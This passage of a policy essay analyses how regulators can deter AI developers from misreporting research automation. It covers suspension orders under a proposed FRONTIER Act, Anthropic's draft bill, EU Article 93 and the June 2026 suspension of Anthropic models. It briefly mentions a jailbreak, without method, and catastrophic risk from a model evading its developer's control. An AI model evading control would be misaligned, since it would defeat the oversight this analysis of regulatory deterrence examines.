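If the regulator suspends a model only for as long as an honest report would have required, the developer still gains by lying. Suppose an honest report would bring a 90-day pause, and a developer that lies has a 20% chance of being caught and given the same pause later. Lying cuts its average pause from 90 days to 18. To remove that gain, the regulator would have to suspend the model for at least 450 days when it catches a lie.

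### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover all or part of the model's development, its sale or the developer's own use of it. For example, it could let customers keep using a model but forbid the developer to run research agents on it.

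The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment of the risk. Before that, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The Secretary would have to lift any order once the risk had passed, so could not keep a model suspended for 450 days solely to punish the developer for lying.

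A developer would find it hard to escape a suspension order by reorganising, because the order would bind its affiliates and successors. Moving a model to a subsidiary with few assets might let the developer avoid paying a fine, but the model would still be suspended. The order would also normally cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

The maximum fine for disobeying, $10 million per violation per day, is less than 6% of the example developer's daily revenue. If it ignored a 90-day order and the government treated this as one continuing violation, it would pay $900 million and take in $16 billion. The bill's other sanctions would matter more. A court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who willfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind outsiders who knew of it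 and helped the developer break it, which might include a cloud company that kept the model running.

A regulator can easily tell whether a developer has stopped selling a model, but not whether the developer's researchers have stopped using it. Enforcing a ban on internal use would therefore need the same kind of audit as checking a report on AI research automation. But an order that stopped only sales could make matters worse, because the developer could use the idle chips, which it would have to pay for anyway, to automate more of its research.

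### Anthropic's draft bill and the European Commission

Anthropic has been circulating a narrower bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. As in the FRONTIER Act, the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's bill covers such risks only when they come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

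Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a politically motivated order. It would also slow the government down, and the developer would hold much of the evidence the government needed. By mid-October 2026 Congress had passed neither bill.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, but the maximum fine for the developer in the example would be $1.95 billion. If a fifth of the developer's sales were in Europe, those sales would bring in that much in less than two months. The power covers only the European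 market, so it would not stop the developer from using the model for research in California.

### Whether a false report is enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, a false report would not by itself allow the government to suspend a model. If a developer knowingly published a false transparency report, the government could fine the developer and ask a court to make it comply, presumably by correcting the report. An emergency order would require an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that reported 15% automation when the true figure was 40% would not necessarily have created one.

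Exposing a lie could still lead to an order. If a developer's verification organisation learned from new information that the developer had made materially misleading statements in an earlier report to the government, it would have seven days to report this and to say whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe. If it concluded that a model posed such a risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

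Anthropic's draft also requires an imminent risk. The European test is looser, so the Commission could argue that it can't safely leave a model on the market after the provider has misled it. But it would have to explain why a fine and a corrected report were not enough.

US nuclear law goes further by allowing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revoke a licence over a material false statement in the application, without showing that the plant is unsafe. Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from operating a frontier model unless they had filed a statement of who they are and who owns them, though the penalty for a false statement would be only $10,000 a day. Congress could require the statement to include an automation figure, and suspend the developer's registration for a fixed 90 days if a court found that it had lied. The penalty for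 misreporting would then include the full $16 billion cost of a halt.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both for everyone that night. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown, but did cover foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States.

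The government's order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). The government was not responding to a false report by Anthropic. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*, Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

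Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated June 30, 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it began restoring access the day after the letter. The order got Anthropic to change its product within weeks, which a fine might not have done.

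Anthropic does not appear to have published what the suspension cost. Its revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, so 18 days of sales at the average rate would have been about $2.3 billion. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because its other models stayed on sale. Revenue grew 47% in the following quarter. After the order, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its share offering before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, but the offering went ahead in November 2026.

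Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). This threat gives developers a reason to fix jailbreaks but little reason to report them, because a developer that expects any bad news to lead to a suspension may prefer that the government not hear it.

### Liability compared with safety regulation

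A regulator that can suspend models can also tell developers in advance what precautions to take. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations in choosing between such rules and liability for accidents. Liability is better if firms know more than the regulator about their risks and how to reduce them, because it lets firms choose their own precautions. Regulation is better if firms couldn't pay for the harm or might never face a lawsuit. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, favors liability, because courts act only when someone sues, while a regulator also has to supervise firms that never cause an accident. But supervising a handful of frontier developers should be fairly cheap.

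Developers that misreport automation know more than the regulator but couldn't pay for the harm. They might also escape a lawsuit, since hiding how they built a model hides evidence of what went wrong. However, a developer's better knowledge only helps if it has a reason to use it. In the running example, a developer with $200 billion knows it should spend $9 billion on care but spends $1 billion. If victims had only an even chance of winning their case, it would spend about $0.4 billion.

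Suppose there are two such developers. One has automated little of its research and could cause $1,250 billion of harm, so it should spend $4 billion on care. The other has automated much more and could cause $5,000 billion of harm, so it should spend $9 billion. A regulator that can't tell them apart might order both to spend $6.9 billion, the best level for the average harm. The results are as follows, in billions of dollars, where the cost to society is care plus expected harm:

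| Rule | Care, less automated developer | Care, more automated developer | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only | 1 | 1 | 32.3 |
| One standard for both | 6.9 | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| Separate standards, true reports | 4 | 9 | 14.0 |
| Separate standards, regulator believes a false report | 4 | 4 | 16.5 |

The regulator's ignorance matters much less here than the developers' inability to pay. Even if the regulator often ordered the wrong precautions, a single standard would be better than liability as long as more than about a fifth of the spending did some good. This result depends on the harm being more than developers can pay for. When they can pay, liability gives them a reason to use what they know, and a single standard could easily do worse.

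True reports would save society another $0.8 billion per developer. But if the more automated developer lies and the regulator believes it, society is worse off than if the regulator had never asked for reports. The lie saves that developer $4.6 billion, so the fines in current law are far too small to deter it. Until a regulator can check the reports or deter lies, it would do better to apply one standard to all developers.

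Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. The regulatory standard sets a minimum level of care, and liability can lead the more dangerous firms to exceed it. In this example, liability would not increase care, because a developer would choose to spend over $6.9 billion on care only if it had more than $3,125 billion to lose. Liability would still give victims some compensation.

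### If the government hesitates

Developers will discount the threat of a suspension if they doubt that the government would carry it out. If the government halted sales after only one in five proven lies, the expected cost of lying would fall from $3.2 billion to $640 million. Governments that depend on a developer have reasons to be lenient, and a suspension immediately hurts the developer's customers.

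A regulator may be more willing to issue a limited order, such as one that stops a developer from using its newest model for research but lets it keep selling older ones. A legislature could also have a developer's permission to operate expire unless an auditor confirmed its report. Officials might still save the developer, but they would have to step in publicly, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they could spare it by doing nothing.

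The June order shows that the US government will sometimes act quickly against a leading developer. But the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A developer on better terms with the government might expect gentler treatment.

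### If the developer holds the evidence

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act requires evidence of an imminent risk, and a developer that understates its automation may be hiding that evidence. The sponsors would address this by giving the verification organisations access to unredacted records and staff. The government could also demand an extra assessment of one of the largest developers at any time, but it may not get the results soon enough. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks even with the company's cooperation, while a provisional order would lapse after 45 days.

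Some evidence will come from outsiders, as the warning about Fable and Mythos did. Outsiders can test models that are on sale, but not ones that a developer uses only for its own research. For evidence about those models, a regulator would depend on auditors, former employees and perhaps the companies that supply computing power.

The regulator could also require developers to prove that their risk is low. It could order every developer to spend the full $9 billion on care unless an auditor confirmed that the developer had automated little of its research. Developers would then gain nothing by reporting a low figure without verification, so the regulator would not need a large fine to deter it. The regulator would still need to check that developers took the care it ordered, and auditors could still make mistakes.

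Honest developers that couldn't prove their figures would bear the cost of this rule. In the example, the less automated developer would spend $9 billion when $4 billion was enough. The average cost to society would be about $15.3 billion, slightly more than under a single standard of $6.9 billion but less than believing a false report would cost. The rule would also give the less automated developer a reason to keep good records and invite auditors in, since proving its figure would save it $5 billion.
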